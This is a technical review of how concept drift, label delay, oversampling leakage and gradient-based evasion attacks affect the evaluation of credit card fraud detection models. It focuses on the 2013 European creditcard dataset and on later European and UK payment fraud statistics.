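# Concept drift and adversarial testing of fraud detection models trained on old transaction data

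## How do fraud models work, and what do drift and adversarial attack mean for them?

A fraud detection model is a classifier that estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent. Banks, card processors and online shops train such models on past transactions whose outcome they already know, and use the scores to decide which new payments to accept, block or pass to a person. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts worldwide losses to card fraud in 2024 at $33.41 billion.

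Payments are hard to classify because they keep changing after a model is trained. Customers shop differently from one year to the next, and criminals change their methods, sometimes because the detector stopped their previous one. Yet researchers testing how easily a fraud model can be fooled tend to use one short, old sample, often two days of European card payments from September 2013.

How useful such a test is today depends on its temporal validity, the degree to which a result measured on one period holds for the period people use it to describe. Old data may misstate detection, so that the share of fraud a model catches in a 2013 sample is a poor guide to the share it would catch now. They may also misstate vulnerability, so that the ease of getting past a model in that sample is a poor guide to the ease of doing so now. Either can be true without the other, since a model might catch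 less fraud every year without becoming easier to fool on purpose, or become easier to fool while its detection rate holds.

### One payment, from request to label

Suppose a customer buys a €90 pair of headphones from an online shop late one evening. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, divides the system that handles such a payment into five layers of control, based on the one their industrial partner runs. The first layer, the terminal, checks the card's status, balance and spending limit and the number of attempts, and for an online purchase it has a few milliseconds to answer. The second layer consists of blocking rules, which are if-then statements that investigators write by hand. Real rules are confidential, so the paper gives an invented one that denies any internet payment on an unsecured website. Blocking rules use only the payment request and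 ignore the card's history. They have to be right nearly every time, because each false alarm turns away a genuine customer. The headphone purchase passes both layers and goes through, but the system continues to check for fraud afterward.

So far the system has only a few raw features: merchant, cardholder, amount, date and time. Spending €90 at 11 p.m. may be unusual for this card even if it isn't unusual in general, so the system computes aggregated features that summarise the card's past, such as average weekly spending, the number of purchases that day or in that shop, and the location of the last purchase. Other aggregated features describe the merchant. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the average number of frauds at a terminal over the past few days, which customers and thieves generally cannot see. The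 raw and aggregated features together make up the feature vector, x.

Two more layers, scoring rules and a trained model, also use x. Scoring rules, which are also handwritten, might give 0.95 to any payment that follows another within an hour from a different continent. The trained model weighs many features at once, so it can pick up patterns that no investigator has put into a rule. It estimates P(y = 1 | x), the probability of fraud (y = 1) given the features. The rules and the model can contradict each other, so in the set-up of *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing such rules, every accept, alert or decline rule has a priority that settles the conflict.

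Firms run their fraud models at different points. In the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, the model runs just after authorisation, in time to block the card before the next fraud. In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), Tax, de Vries and colleagues at the travel site Booking.com describe systems that can also stop the customer's request itself.

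In the last layer, investigators phone cardholders about suspicious payments, and they can make only a limited number of these checks a day. That daily number, k, is the alert budget, and it sets the decision threshold. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues model this by ranking the day's payments by score and raising alerts on the top k. If 200,000 payments arrive and the team can check 100, the headphone purchase triggers a call only if fewer than 100 payments score higher, so a score that leads to a call on a quiet Tuesday might not lead to one on the Friday before Christmas. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since real systems raise alerts as payments come in, without waiting for the full ranking. Raising more alerts than the team can handle achieves little. Banks drop the surplus or move it to a backlog, according to *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy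 for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020), and investigators who get too many false alarms may start to ignore the alerts.

The simplest arrangement uses one cut-off score, but two are more common. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation*, describes a system that approves payments below the lower score, blocks those above the upper one and sends the rest to an analyst. Staff capacity limits how wide the range between the two scores can be.

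If an investigator calls about the headphones, the answer takes between a few minutes and several days, according to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022). If nobody calls, the label depends on the customer noticing the charge and disputing it. After a set period, such as a month, any undisputed payment counts as genuine. The label delay is the time between a payment and when its true label is known.

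The delay also distorts the data. A fraud that the model missed and the customer overlooked enters the next training set as a genuine payment. Tax and colleagues point out that a blocked payment never gets a confirmed label, because nobody learns whether it was fraudulent. The fast labels come almost entirely from alerts, which are payments the current model flagged as suspicious. The usual practice is to retrain once a day on a little of this skewed recent data and a great deal of older data.

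### What can drift

Write P(x, y) for the joint distribution of features and labels, that is, how often each combination of payment and outcome occurs. Drift is any change in P(x, y) over time. The distribution factors in two ways, and the factors are the things that can change:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x) = P(x | y) · P(y)

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. In December people buy more presents online, so late-night €90 electronics purchases become common, but each one is as likely to be fraud as it was in October. A model that had learned P(y | x) perfectly would need no changes. Real models learn it well only where they had plenty of training examples, so covariate shift reduces their accuracy when it moves payments into regions that the old data barely covered. The alert budget also covers a smaller share of payments, because there are more of them and still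 only k checks.

Prior shift is a change in P(y), the share of payments that are fraudulent. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) adds the condition that P(x | y) stays fixed, so fraud looks the same as before but becomes more or less common. A large theft of card numbers could have that effect. If the fraud rate doubled from 0.2% to 0.4%, then by Bayes' rule the odds of fraud would roughly double for every payment, and a payment whose true fraud probability was 30% would now have one of about 46%. A model trained before the theft would still rank payments in the right order, but its scores would all be too low.

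Concept drift in the strict sense is a change in P(y | x), meaning that the same features now imply a different probability of fraud. For example, small late-night purchases from one kind of shop might almost always be genuine until a gang starts using stolen card numbers there. The old model would keep approving these purchases, and its ranking of payments by risk would be wrong. The doubled fraud rate in the previous example also changes P(y | x), but it multiplies the odds of fraud by the same factor for every payment, so their ranking doesn't change.

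Moreno-Torres and colleagues avoid this overlap by asking whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. They put card fraud in the first group, which rules out prior shift under their definitions. This is hard to accept for payments. A stolen-card purchase looks odd because a thief has the card, so it is at least as plausible that the label causes the features. Tax and colleagues list all three kinds of shift without the causal condition, which suits fraud better.

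Adversarial drift is drift that fraudsters cause by changing their behaviour in response to the detector, and it can alter any of the factors above. If large purchases trigger alerts, for example, thieves make smaller ones. Tax and colleagues expect such drift to be gradual usually, because fraudsters do more of whatever goes undetected and less of whatever fails. Fraudsters also occasionally retry old attacks to see whether the detector still catches them. Natural drift has causes unrelated to the detector, such as holidays, Covid-19 or a redesigned checkout page, and a redesign tends to change the data overnight. An improved model elsewhere in the same firm can also cause natural drift. A better check at login removes some fraudsters before they reach the payment page, which changes the mix of transactions the payment model receives.

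Several of these usually happen together. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the case where both factors change at once because they considered it rare and, at the time, "impossible to solve". That case should arise in fraud data whenever customers' habits and criminals' methods change in the same month.

Rarity makes drift in fraud hard to see. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, overall traffic is a mixture:

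P(x) = 0.998 · P(x | genuine) + 0.002 · P(x | fraud)

If every fraudster switched method overnight, at most 0.2% of payments would look any different. Label delay makes such a change even harder to detect, because until labels arrive, a change in P(y | x) is detectable only if P(x) changes with it, as Tax and colleagues note. Deng proves that no procedure can guarantee the current error rate without an assumption about how the missing labels behave. The same payments, scores and labels received so far are consistent with all the recently approved payments being genuine and with all of them being fraud.

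Many papers call all of this "concept drift". Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, for example, use the term for both holiday shopping and new kinds of fraud. Moreno-Torres and colleagues called the confusion over terms a disservice to the field. They found one published definition of covariate shift that amounted to a change in P(y | x), which the usual definition holds constant. Readers who see "concept drift" in a fraud paper have to check which distribution the authors measured.

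### Kinds of attack

An evasion attack changes a fraudulent transaction so that a trained model accepts it, without changing the model. Lunghi and colleagues regard evasion as the main danger in payments because criminals seldom have access to a bank's training data.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants misleading examples in the data the owner will use to retrain the model, so that the new model learns something false. Lunghi and colleagues think this is very difficult against a large processor, because a few planted payments are a tiny share of the enormous number processed each day. But they add that a system that retrains to keep up with drift may give recent data extra weight, and then fewer planted examples might be enough.

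Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has its structure and weights, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Attackers who lack full knowledge commonly train a surrogate model to imitate the target, using either the target's responses or similar data. They then design fraud that gets past the surrogate, expecting it to get past the target too. Such attacks can transfer between quite different kinds of model. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) altered transactions to mislead a logistic regression and found that the same transactions also misled a random forest, a large set of decision trees.

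A feature-space attack edits the model's input numbers directly, whether or not a real transaction could produce them. Fok and colleagues ran this type of attack. In the altered transaction that they print in full, each of the 30 inputs moved by about 2.2 units. The amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53, a change any shopper could make. But 28 of the other inputs are anonymised mixtures of the original fields, which nobody at a checkout can adjust individually. Some edits produce records that could not exist. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a payment that falls partly in one category and partly in another, which a bank could reject before the model scored it. A feature-space attack therefore measures how sensitive a model is to its inputs, but establishing whether a thief could exploit that sensitivity takes further work.

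### Measuring detection, attack and decay

Accuracy, the share of all payments that a model classifies correctly, is a poor measure of fraud detection because fraud is so rare. In the 2013 card sample, 492 of 284,807 payments (0.17%) are fraudulent, so a program that approves everything is 99.83% accurate and catches no fraud. Accuracy also barely changes under attack. When Fok and colleagues attacked their logistic regression, the share of frauds it caught fell from 92% to 56%, but accuracy stayed at 0.99. Their test set contained roughly 57,000 payments, 98 of them fraudulent, so the attack let through about 35 more frauds, or 0.06% of all payments.

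Precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be fraud, matters more to the people who handle the alerts. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measure it at the alert budget, as the number of frauds among the day's k alerts divided by k. Precision changes with the fraud rate even when the model stays the same. For example, a model that catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments has a precision of 13% if 0.17% of payments are fraudulent and 48% if 1% are. A prior shift can therefore make a model look better or worse, and researchers can make it look better by adding extra frauds to the test set.

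Recall, the share of frauds that the model detects, does not have that problem, and it can also be used to measure the effect of attacks. Suppose the model detects 90 of the 100 frauds in a test period. After the fraudsters alter their transactions, it still detects 60 of those 90.

- Clean recall = frauds detected without an attack ÷ all frauds = 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90
- Robust recall = frauds still detected under attack ÷ all frauds = 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60
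- Attack success rate = previously detected frauds that escape ÷ previously detected frauds = 30 ÷ 90 = 0.33

If the frauds that the model originally missed stay missed under attack, robust recall equals clean recall × (1 − attack success rate). Quoting the attack success rate alone can mislead. The rate is only 0.10 for a poor model that detects 50 frauds and still catches 45 under attack, but 0.33 for the model that still catches 60. The rate is also easy to confuse with the share of all frauds that get through under attack. In the experiment by Fok and colleagues, that share was 44%, but 8% got through without an attack, which gives an attack success rate of 39%.

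All of these figures depend on the threshold. A looser threshold raises recall but may produce more alerts than anyone can check, so comparisons between models or years are fair only at the same alert budget.

For change over time, malware research supplies a measure. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, split the test data into successive periods, compute a metric M separately on each, and take the normalised area under the resulting curve. They call it area under time, or AUT:

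AUT(M, N) = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, for k = 1 to N − 1, of (M(k) + M(k + 1)) / 2

Here N is the number of test periods and M(k) is the metric in period k alone. For example, a frozen model, one that nobody updates after its first training, might have recall of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.50 over four months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.875, 0.825 and 0.65, and their mean gives an AUT of 0.78. A model with perfect recall throughout would score 1. Kan and colleagues trained two detectors of malicious Android apps on data from 2014 and tested them month by month on data from 2015 to 2018. The detectors' AUTs were 0.50 and 0.49, calculated with F1, a score that combines precision and recall. These figures are for app detectors and can't be applied to payment fraud models.

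M can be any metric between 0 and 1. AUT summarises how well detection holds up as the data move away from the training period when M is clean recall, and how well resistance to attack holds up when M is robust recall. A steady 0.78 and a collapse in the final month can give the same AUT, so the monthly figures belong beside it. AUT also requires dated transactions, with every training example earlier than every test example. Attack studies on financial data do not always meet that condition. Zeng and colleagues (August 2026) treat all four of their datasets as static and do not divide them into periods, so AUT cannot be computed for their experiments.

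## What can an adversarial test on two days of 2013 card data show?

An adversarial test on the 2013 card sample can show that a particular model has a weakness on those two days of payments. It gives weaker evidence about how serious the weakness is, and almost none about whether it would last. These limits come partly from the sample itself and partly from how researchers split and balance it.

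### What the sample contains and leaves out

The *creditcard* dataset contains 284,807 payments, 492 of them fraudulent. According to its entry on the data-sharing site OpenML (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015), the data came from a research project between the payment company Worldline and the Université Libre de Bruxelles.

Each payment has a label and 30 inputs. Time counts the seconds since the first payment, and its last value is 172,792, eight seconds short of 48 hours. Amount is the sum paid. The other 28 inputs, V1 to V28, are principal components, which are weighted sums of the original fields. If u is the list of original fields for one payment, m the average of each field and W a grid of weights, then

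V = W · (u − m)

Principal component analysis chooses the weights so that the components are uncorrelated and the first few capture as much of the variation as possible. For confidentiality, the dataset's creators published neither the original fields nor the weights. Without them, nobody can work backward from V to u. Hayat and Magnier (2025) make this point in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, where they criticise a paper that claimed to do it.

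Two days in September don't include the Christmas rush and can't cover a full working week and a weekend. The entry doesn't specify which days they were. *Impact of Sampling Techniques and Data Leakage on XGBoost Performance* (Kabane, 2024) converted Time into an hour of the day by counting from midnight, but nothing in the description confirms that the first payment happened at midnight.

The 492 frauds also reflect only the methods in use over 48 hours, which gave fraudsters little time to notice that their payments were failing and try something else. If some did switch methods on the second day, the change would be hard to see because the file has no card or merchant identifiers. The file also has no record of which payments Worldline's own system flagged or of any change to that system, so researchers can't use it to study how fraud responds to a model update.

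The data include each payment's final label but not the date when anyone learned it. A researcher who trains a model on the first day and tests it on the second is therefore using labels that a bank might have waited weeks to get.

Studies of drift need much longer records than the two-day public sample. Each run in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) covers 21 days of in-person payments, with seven days for training, a seven-day gap, and seven days for testing. Longer public datasets exist, but they have other problems.

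### How *Foe for Fraud* attacks a model

Fok and colleagues published their attack on this sample in August 2025, and they print enough numbers for a reader to check much of it. They put a random 80% of the payments in the training set and 20% in the test set. They describe the split as stratified, which means that both parts have the same share of fraud. They also added artificial frauds using a method called SMOTE, explained below, and trained a logistic regression. This model gives each payment a score z and turns it into a probability p:

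z = w₁x₁ + … + w₃₀x₃₀ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each weight w sets how strongly an input pushes the score up or down. The attack, the fast gradient sign method, finds the direction in which each input would increase the model's error and moves every input by the same amount, ε, in that direction:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is the model's error on that payment, and ∇ₓJ is the rate at which the error changes with each input. For a fraud, logistic regression gives ∇ₓJ = −(1 − p) · w, so each input moves against the sign of its own weight. The new score is

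z* = z − ε · (|w₁| + … + |w₃₀|)

The attack therefore subtracts the same amount from the score of every fraud it moves. This is the largest reduction possible while keeping each input within ε of its original value. Frauds that scored only slightly above the threshold escape detection, and the others would need a larger ε.

Fok and colleagues set ε to 2.2 and altered only the test frauds that the model had caught, which cut recall from 0.92 to 0.56. They then gave the 36 altered frauds that the model now missed to a random forest trained on the same dataset, which missed 34 of them.

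### How large is a change of 2.2?

Fok and colleagues call changes of this kind subtle. A change of 2.2 is about two seconds for Time, in a two-day record, and it is also tiny for Amount, which has a standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread) of about 250. Time and Amount moved as far as the other inputs, and they look unchanged only because their values are spread over a much larger range. The small apparent change in these two inputs therefore does not support Fok and colleagues' conclusion that the attack targets the abstract components.

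The components vary far less. According to the statistics on the *creditcard* page, the median standard deviation across the components and Amount is 0.96, and the smallest is 0.33. The attack makes all 28 shifts at once, and a shift of 2.2 is more than two standard deviations for a typical component and nearly seven for the one that varies least.

Nobody has shown that a real purchase could produce the altered components. To find out, someone would have to use the weights W to recover the purchase those components describe, then check whether a shop could process it. It might be an ordinary payment at a different shop, or it might require a negative number of earlier purchases or a change to the card's history that a thief cannot make. Finding out what fraudsters can change in practice would require data beyond this file.

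### How solid are the numbers?

Fok and colleagues' confusion matrix for the forest before the attack appears to have its axes swapped. The matrix, which counts payments by actual and predicted class, lists 96 frauds caught, none missed and 5 genuine payments wrongly flagged. Those counts give precision of 0.95 and recall of 1.00, but the paper reports precision of 1.00 and recall of 0.95. The reported scores match the matrix only if the axes are swapped, so that the forest missed 5 frauds and raised no false alarms. In that case, the test set contains 101 frauds.

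A total of 101 frauds also fits the logistic regression results. If the model caught 93 of them before the attack and 57 afterward, its recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56, the reported values. The difference of 36 matches the number of altered frauds given to the forest. A stratified split would have put 98 frauds in the test set, and no whole numbers out of 98 reproduce all three figures, so the split was probably an ordinary random one.

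These counts make it possible to work out how much of each result could be luck. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed rate r in n cases:

(r + c²/2n ± c · √(r(1 − r)/n + c²/4n²)) / (1 + c²/n), with c = 1.96

For 34 out of 36, this is 0.902 ± 0.083, or about 82% to 98%.

| Measure | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
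| Clean recall, logistic regression | 93 of 101 | 0.92 | 0.85 to 0.96 |
| Robust recall, logistic regression | 57 of 101 | 0.56 | 0.47 to 0.66 |
| Attack success rate, logistic regression | 36 of 93 | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.49 |
| Transfer to the random forest | 34 of 36 | 0.94 | 0.82 to 0.98 |

The intervals cover only the chance variation in which frauds ended up in the test set, and they assume that the frauds are independent. A thief may use one stolen card several times in an hour. If the 36 frauds came from a dozen cards, the true uncertainty is wider, but this can't be checked without card identifiers. The intervals also leave out variation from using another random split or a differently tuned forest. They can't account for differences between months, because the sample comes from a single month.

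The 94% transfer rate also covers only the 36 altered frauds that had already fooled the logistic regression. The forest originally caught 96 of the 101 frauds. If the 36 altered frauds replaced their originals and the rest stayed the same, it would still catch between 62 and 67, depending on how many of the 5 frauds it originally missed are among the 34 that evaded it after being altered. Its recall would fall from 0.95 to between 0.61 and 0.66, which is a serious loss but much smaller than a 94% transfer rate suggests.

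It is also uncertain why the attack transferred. Fok and colleagues suggest that the two models learned similar boundaries from the same data. They did not test another possibility, that a large shift in every component moves a payment into a region where the forest's training data had few or no frauds, and that the forest tends to classify payments there as genuine by default. Shifting the same frauds by 2.2 in random directions would help to separate the two explanations. If the forest misclassified the randomly shifted frauds nearly as often, the attack's success would owe little to the logistic regression.

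The 0.56 is also questionable. Fok and colleagues found that recall stopped falling once ε passed 2.2, and they suggest that the attack had reached its maximum effect, perhaps because the altered frauds were by then too far from the originals. This explanation can't be right for a logistic regression. Every increase in ε lowers the score in the formula for z*, so recall should keep falling until it reaches zero.

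The attack must have stopped changing some of the frauds. The software may have capped the input values. Rounding could also be the cause. If the model's fraud probability p is almost 1, the computer can store 1 − p as zero, which makes the gradient zero and leaves the payment unchanged. Both explanations are guesses. If rounding was the cause, many of the 57 frauds that stayed caught were never really attacked, and 0.56 may overstate the model's robust recall.

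### Does oversampling inflate the scores?

SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, gives a model more frauds to learn from by inventing new ones between real ones. It takes a real fraud xᵢ, picks one of its nearest neighbours among the other frauds, xₖ, and creates a point somewhere on the line between them:

x_new = xᵢ + δ · (xₖ − xᵢ), with δ a random number between 0 and 1

If the two frauds are for €20 and €60 and δ is 0.25, the new fraud is for €30, and its other inputs also lie a quarter of the way from the first fraud to the second. The 2013 sample needs 283,823 artificial frauds, or about 577 for each real one, to make fraud as common as genuine payments.

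If a researcher runs SMOTE on the whole file and then splits it at random, some real frauds end up in the test set while about 80% of the points made from them go into the training set. This is a form of data leakage, meaning that training uses information the model would not have in real use. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a dataset on telephone customers who cancel, describes the same fault as pairs of neighbours that span the split. The audit found inflated scores when SMOTE was run before the split, but not when the rare class was given more weight before the split.

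Fok and colleagues do not say whether they ran SMOTE before or after the split. The forest's confusion matrix contains 56,962 payments, 20% of the original file. If they had balanced the whole file first, a 20% test set would have held nearly 114,000 payments, half of them frauds. The forest's test set therefore shows no sign of artificial frauds, and there is no good reason to accuse the study of running SMOTE before the split.

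Other studies of the same file have often balanced the classes before splitting the data into training and test sets. Hayat and Magnier reviewed 20 methods and confirmed or suspected this mistake in about half. To show how much it can inflate a model's scores, they made it deliberately with a network that had no hidden layer, and reported recall of 0.94 and precision of 0.98. With 16 hidden neurons, recall reached 0.999.

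The paper attributes the effect to leakage but includes no version without leakage for comparison, and part of the effect has a simpler cause: half of the test set was fraud. With that balance, a recall of 0.939 and a precision of 0.976 mean that the model wrongly flagged about 2.3% of genuine payments. At the real fraud rate of 0.17%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 7%.

In Kabane's comparison, XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, had 100% recall when SMOTE was applied before the split and 92.5% when it was applied after. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* calls this a controlled comparison, but Kabane took the first figure from another paper, whose model may have differed in other ways. In Kabane's own experiments, applying SMOTE correctly, after the split, raised recall by only one percentage point over no balancing, and precision fell from 96.5% to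 93%.

*ERP-RiskBench* (Mishra, 2026) deliberately runs SMOTE before the split and compares the result with a clean procedure. It measures the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing on this file would score about 0.002. The best model scored 0.589 with the clean procedure, and running SMOTE before the split raised the score by more than 0.15. That is a large error from one misplaced line of code, but Mishra doesn't separate the effect of leaked neighbours from that of a test set with more fraud in it.

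Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, tested many leakage errors on 2,047 datasets. Oversampling before the split inflated scores, whether the extra rows were SMOTE's artificial points or plain copies. Fitting the principal components on the whole dataset before splitting raised the score by only about 0.001. This is reassuring for the 2013 sample, because its creators converted the fields to principal components before releasing the file.

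These four studies show how leakage distorts clean scores, but they did not measure its effect on robust recall because none of them attacked a model. Oversampling affects an attack test in another way, even when researchers do it correctly. A model trained on equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments behaves as if half of all payments were fraudulent. On the real mixture, its fraud odds are about 578 times too high, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true fraud probability of about 0.17%, the average for the file.

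If Fok and colleagues balanced the classes equally and used the usual threshold of 0.5, their model flagged every payment it scored as riskier than average. This fits their reported precision of 0.17, which implies about 550 alerts on the test set, or nearly 1,400 a day for the whole file. A team that can check 100 payments a day would need a much stricter threshold. The logistic regression would then catch fewer frauds even before the shift, and the same shift of 2.2 would let through some of the frauds it still caught in the experiment.

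### Does a random split hide drift?

A random split mixes the two days together, which gives the model advantages that a bank does not have. The model trains on some payments that happened after the ones it is tested on. It may also train on one purchase by a thief and be tested on another that the same thief made minutes later.

Roth measured how much mixing earlier and later payments changes a model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen genuine payment. One evaluation split the data at random into five parts and tested on each in turn. Another trained on earlier payments and tested on later ones, as a bank would. The time-ordered test starts with less training data, which lowers its score for reasons unrelated to time. Roth therefore added a control with training sets of the same growing sizes but with the payments shuffled. The difference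 between the control and the time-ordered test is the effect of time alone.

Roth reports that the random evaluation gave a score 0.12 higher on 20,000 payments from the 2013 sample. The gap was 0.013 on the full file after controlling for size.

The first number is hard to trust. If the subsample had the usual fraud rate, it contained about 35 frauds, or roughly seven in each of five test parts. AUC averages over frauds, so one fraud that drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the score for its part by about 0.14. A few frauds ranked low by chance could produce the whole gap.

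The second gap rests on all 492 frauds, so it is more reliable. It is also small, below the average of 0.023 that Roth found across 14 datasets with genuine timestamps. This is evidence that random splitting does little harm here, but not that results from the file hold up over time. The file covers only 48 hours, so the test payments come at most two days after the training payments, and usually only hours after. If fraud changes over weeks or months, a small gap is expected, because there was little drift in the file to find. The gap doesn't show how a model trained on the file would have done in October 2013, let alone now.

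AUC may also miss the changes that matter. In OpenML's automatic tests on the *creditcard* page, naive Bayes, a simple classifier, reached an AUC of 0.96 but misclassified 2.2% of the payments, about 6,300 errors in a file with 492 frauds. An investigator who sees only the top 100 alerts could notice a big change in their quality while AUC hardly moved.

Before any attack, Mishra's best model had recall of 0.56 on the 2013 sample when tested with a time-ordered procedure, while the forest in *Foe for Fraud* had 0.95 on a random split. The studies also used different models and thresholds, and Roth's result suggests that the order of the payments explains little of the gap. Whatever the cause, recall under attack is hard to interpret without knowing the clean recall and the test protocol.

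### What the test does establish

A single successful attack refutes the claim that a model is robust, however old the data is. Fok and colleagues' logistic regression gave different outputs for payments after their inputs had moved by 2.2, and this will remain true of that model. The attack's transfer to the forest is also informative, because a forest has no gradients to follow and could reasonably have been expected to be harder to attack this way.

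Because the file is public and small, two research groups can also attack the same model on the same frauds to find out which attack is stronger or whether a defence works. They can catch each other's mistakes too, which is much harder with a bank's private records.

The missing weights matter less when a model passes the test. If no change of up to 2.2 in any combination of inputs could get any of the 101 frauds in the test set past a model, then no real purchase within those limits could either, whatever its original fields, because the test would already have covered it. When a model fails, as this one did, it remains unknown whether any of the combinations that fooled it corresponds to something a thief could buy.

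## How have payments and fraud changed since the public data were collected?

The 2013 card sample covers only 48 hours, so evidence of later changes must come from other sources. Central banks, regulators and trade bodies publish yearly fraud figures. In Europe, these show more frauds than in 2013, for smaller sums, with remote purchases making up a larger share of losses. These bodies do not test fraud models, so everything below about how a change would affect a model's features is inference.

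### European card fraud in 2013 and 2024

The European Central Bank (ECB) counted €1.44 billion of fraud in 2013 on cards issued in the single euro payments area (SEPA), according to a summary of its report in PaySys' *Fourth ECB report on card fraud published* (2015). NoCash (2015) gives the number of cases as 11.29 million. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the ECB and the European Banking Authority (EBA), lists €1.3 billion of card fraud for 2024.

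The 2013 total includes fraudulent cash machine withdrawals but the 2024 total does not, so the table adds 2024's 373,000 withdrawals, worth about €135 million.

| Card fraud, cash machines included | 2013 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total value | €1.44 billion | about €1.43 billion |
| Share of the value of all transactions | 0.039% | about 0.027% |
| Number of frauds | 11.3 million | 17.4 million |
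| Average value of a fraud | €128 | €82 |
| Share of fraud value from remote purchases | 66% | about 75% |
| The same share without cash machines | 77% | 83% |

The 2024 figures also leave out the UK, which accounted for 40% of fraud losses on SEPA cards in 2016, according to the ECB's *Fifth report on card fraud* (2018). This may explain much of the fall in the fraud rate. The UK also had a relatively high share of remote fraud, so the rise in that share is probably larger than the table shows. The ECB had already put the remote share at 80% in 2019.

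For a model trained on both shop and online payments, these changes would be covariate shift, because more of the payments it scores are now remote. If the online share of fraud changes faster than the online share of genuine payments, there is also concept drift in the strict sense, because the probability that an online payment is fraudulent changes.

The EBA and ECB found that 0.015% of card payments and 0.068% of remote card payments were fraudulent in 2024, by number, compared with 0.17% in the 2013 sample. If its error rates stayed the same, a model with 13% precision at the sample's fraud rate would have about 6% at the 2024 remote rate. The sample's fraud rate was probably unusually high from the start, since the rate for all SEPA cards was only 0.023% in 2016, so the gap is not all due to prior shift over time.

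The average fraud fell from €104 in 2016 to €82 in 2024, and the average transaction fell from €58 to €45, calculated from ECB totals. Small contactless payments are a likely cause. In both years the average fraud was about 1.8 times the size of the average transaction, so raw amounts, like the Amount column in the 2013 sample, have drifted more than amounts measured against typical spending.

Loss figures also understate how much fraud a detector faces, because they count only the fraud that got through. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, puts card fraud losses at £618 million in 2016 and £595 million in 2025, a fall of 4%. Over the same years, the card fraud that banks blocked rose from £986 million to £1,333 million. Attempted fraud, the sum of the two, therefore grew by about 20%.

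### Strong customer authentication

Since 2020, European law has required payment firms to ask for a second proof of identity, such as approval in a banking app, unless an exemption applies. In 2024, payers completed this check, called strong customer authentication (SCA), for 64% of electronic card payments by value and 40% by number. Within the European Economic Area, card payments without SCA had twice the fraud rate of those with it, according to the EBA and ECB. That comparison does not isolate the effect of SCA, because firms choose which payments to exempt.

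Whether this change is concept drift depends on what the model can see. Let a = 1 if the payer passed SCA and a = 0 otherwise. Then

P(y = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x, a = 1) · P(a = 1 | x) + P(y = 1 | x, a = 0) · P(a = 0 | x)

Suppose one kind of online purchase is fraudulent 0.10% of the time without SCA and 0.05% of the time with it. If the share of payers who pass SCA rises from zero to 60%, the overall fraud rate falls from 0.10% to 0.07%. This is strict concept drift for a model without a among its inputs, because the same x now carries less risk. If the model includes a, the change is only covariate shift, because each combination of x and a keeps its old risk and only how common the combinations are has changed.

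Adding an authentication feature does not fully solve the problem, because the fraud risk linked to that feature can also change. Customers can skip SCA at shops they have put on a list of trusted payees. In the second half of 2022, 0.19% of the value of remote card payments under this exemption was fraudulent. Two years later, the rate was 0.02%. For payments that firms exempted after their own risk analysis, the rate fell only from 0.11% to 0.08%. A model that had learned the 2022 risk of the trusted-payee exemption would have overestimated it roughly ninefold by late 2024.

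The location of the shop's bank has become a strong signal for the same reason. Card fraud rates were 17 times higher when that bank was outside the European Economic Area, where SCA is not compulsory, than for domestic payments. The EBA (2025) also reports that new types of fraud often target exempted payments or trick genuine users into authenticating fraudulent ones. This adversarial drift is a response to SCA more than to fraud detection models.

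UK Finance describes criminals in Britain who persuade customers to reveal one-time passcodes, then use the codes to make purchases or to register the customers' cards in digital wallets on their own phones. The fraudulent payments then pass authentication, which would raise the probability of fraud among authenticated payments.

UK Finance credits authentication with cutting the average loss per case, which for remote purchases fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. It counts each defrauded card as one case, even if the card has several fraudulent payments. The average could have fallen because thieves spend less each time, which would change a model's amount feature, or because banks block the card sooner, which would change the count of recent purchases on the card.

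### Chip cards and tokenised card numbers

A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes a copied magnetic stripe much less useful. European banks had largely switched to chip cards by 2016, and the ECB credits the switch with much of the drop in fraud at cash machines. British losses to counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. In the United States, the switch started only in 2015, after the 2013 sample was collected.

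The usual account is that chip cards push criminals from shops to online purchases. The Kansas City Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, describes that shift in countries that adopted the cards earlier, and the first American figures seemed consistent with it. According to RegReport's *Growth of fraud expanding within payments system outpacing growth of payments* (2018), the rate of in-person card fraud fell notably between 2015 and 2016, while the rate of remote card fraud rose significantly.

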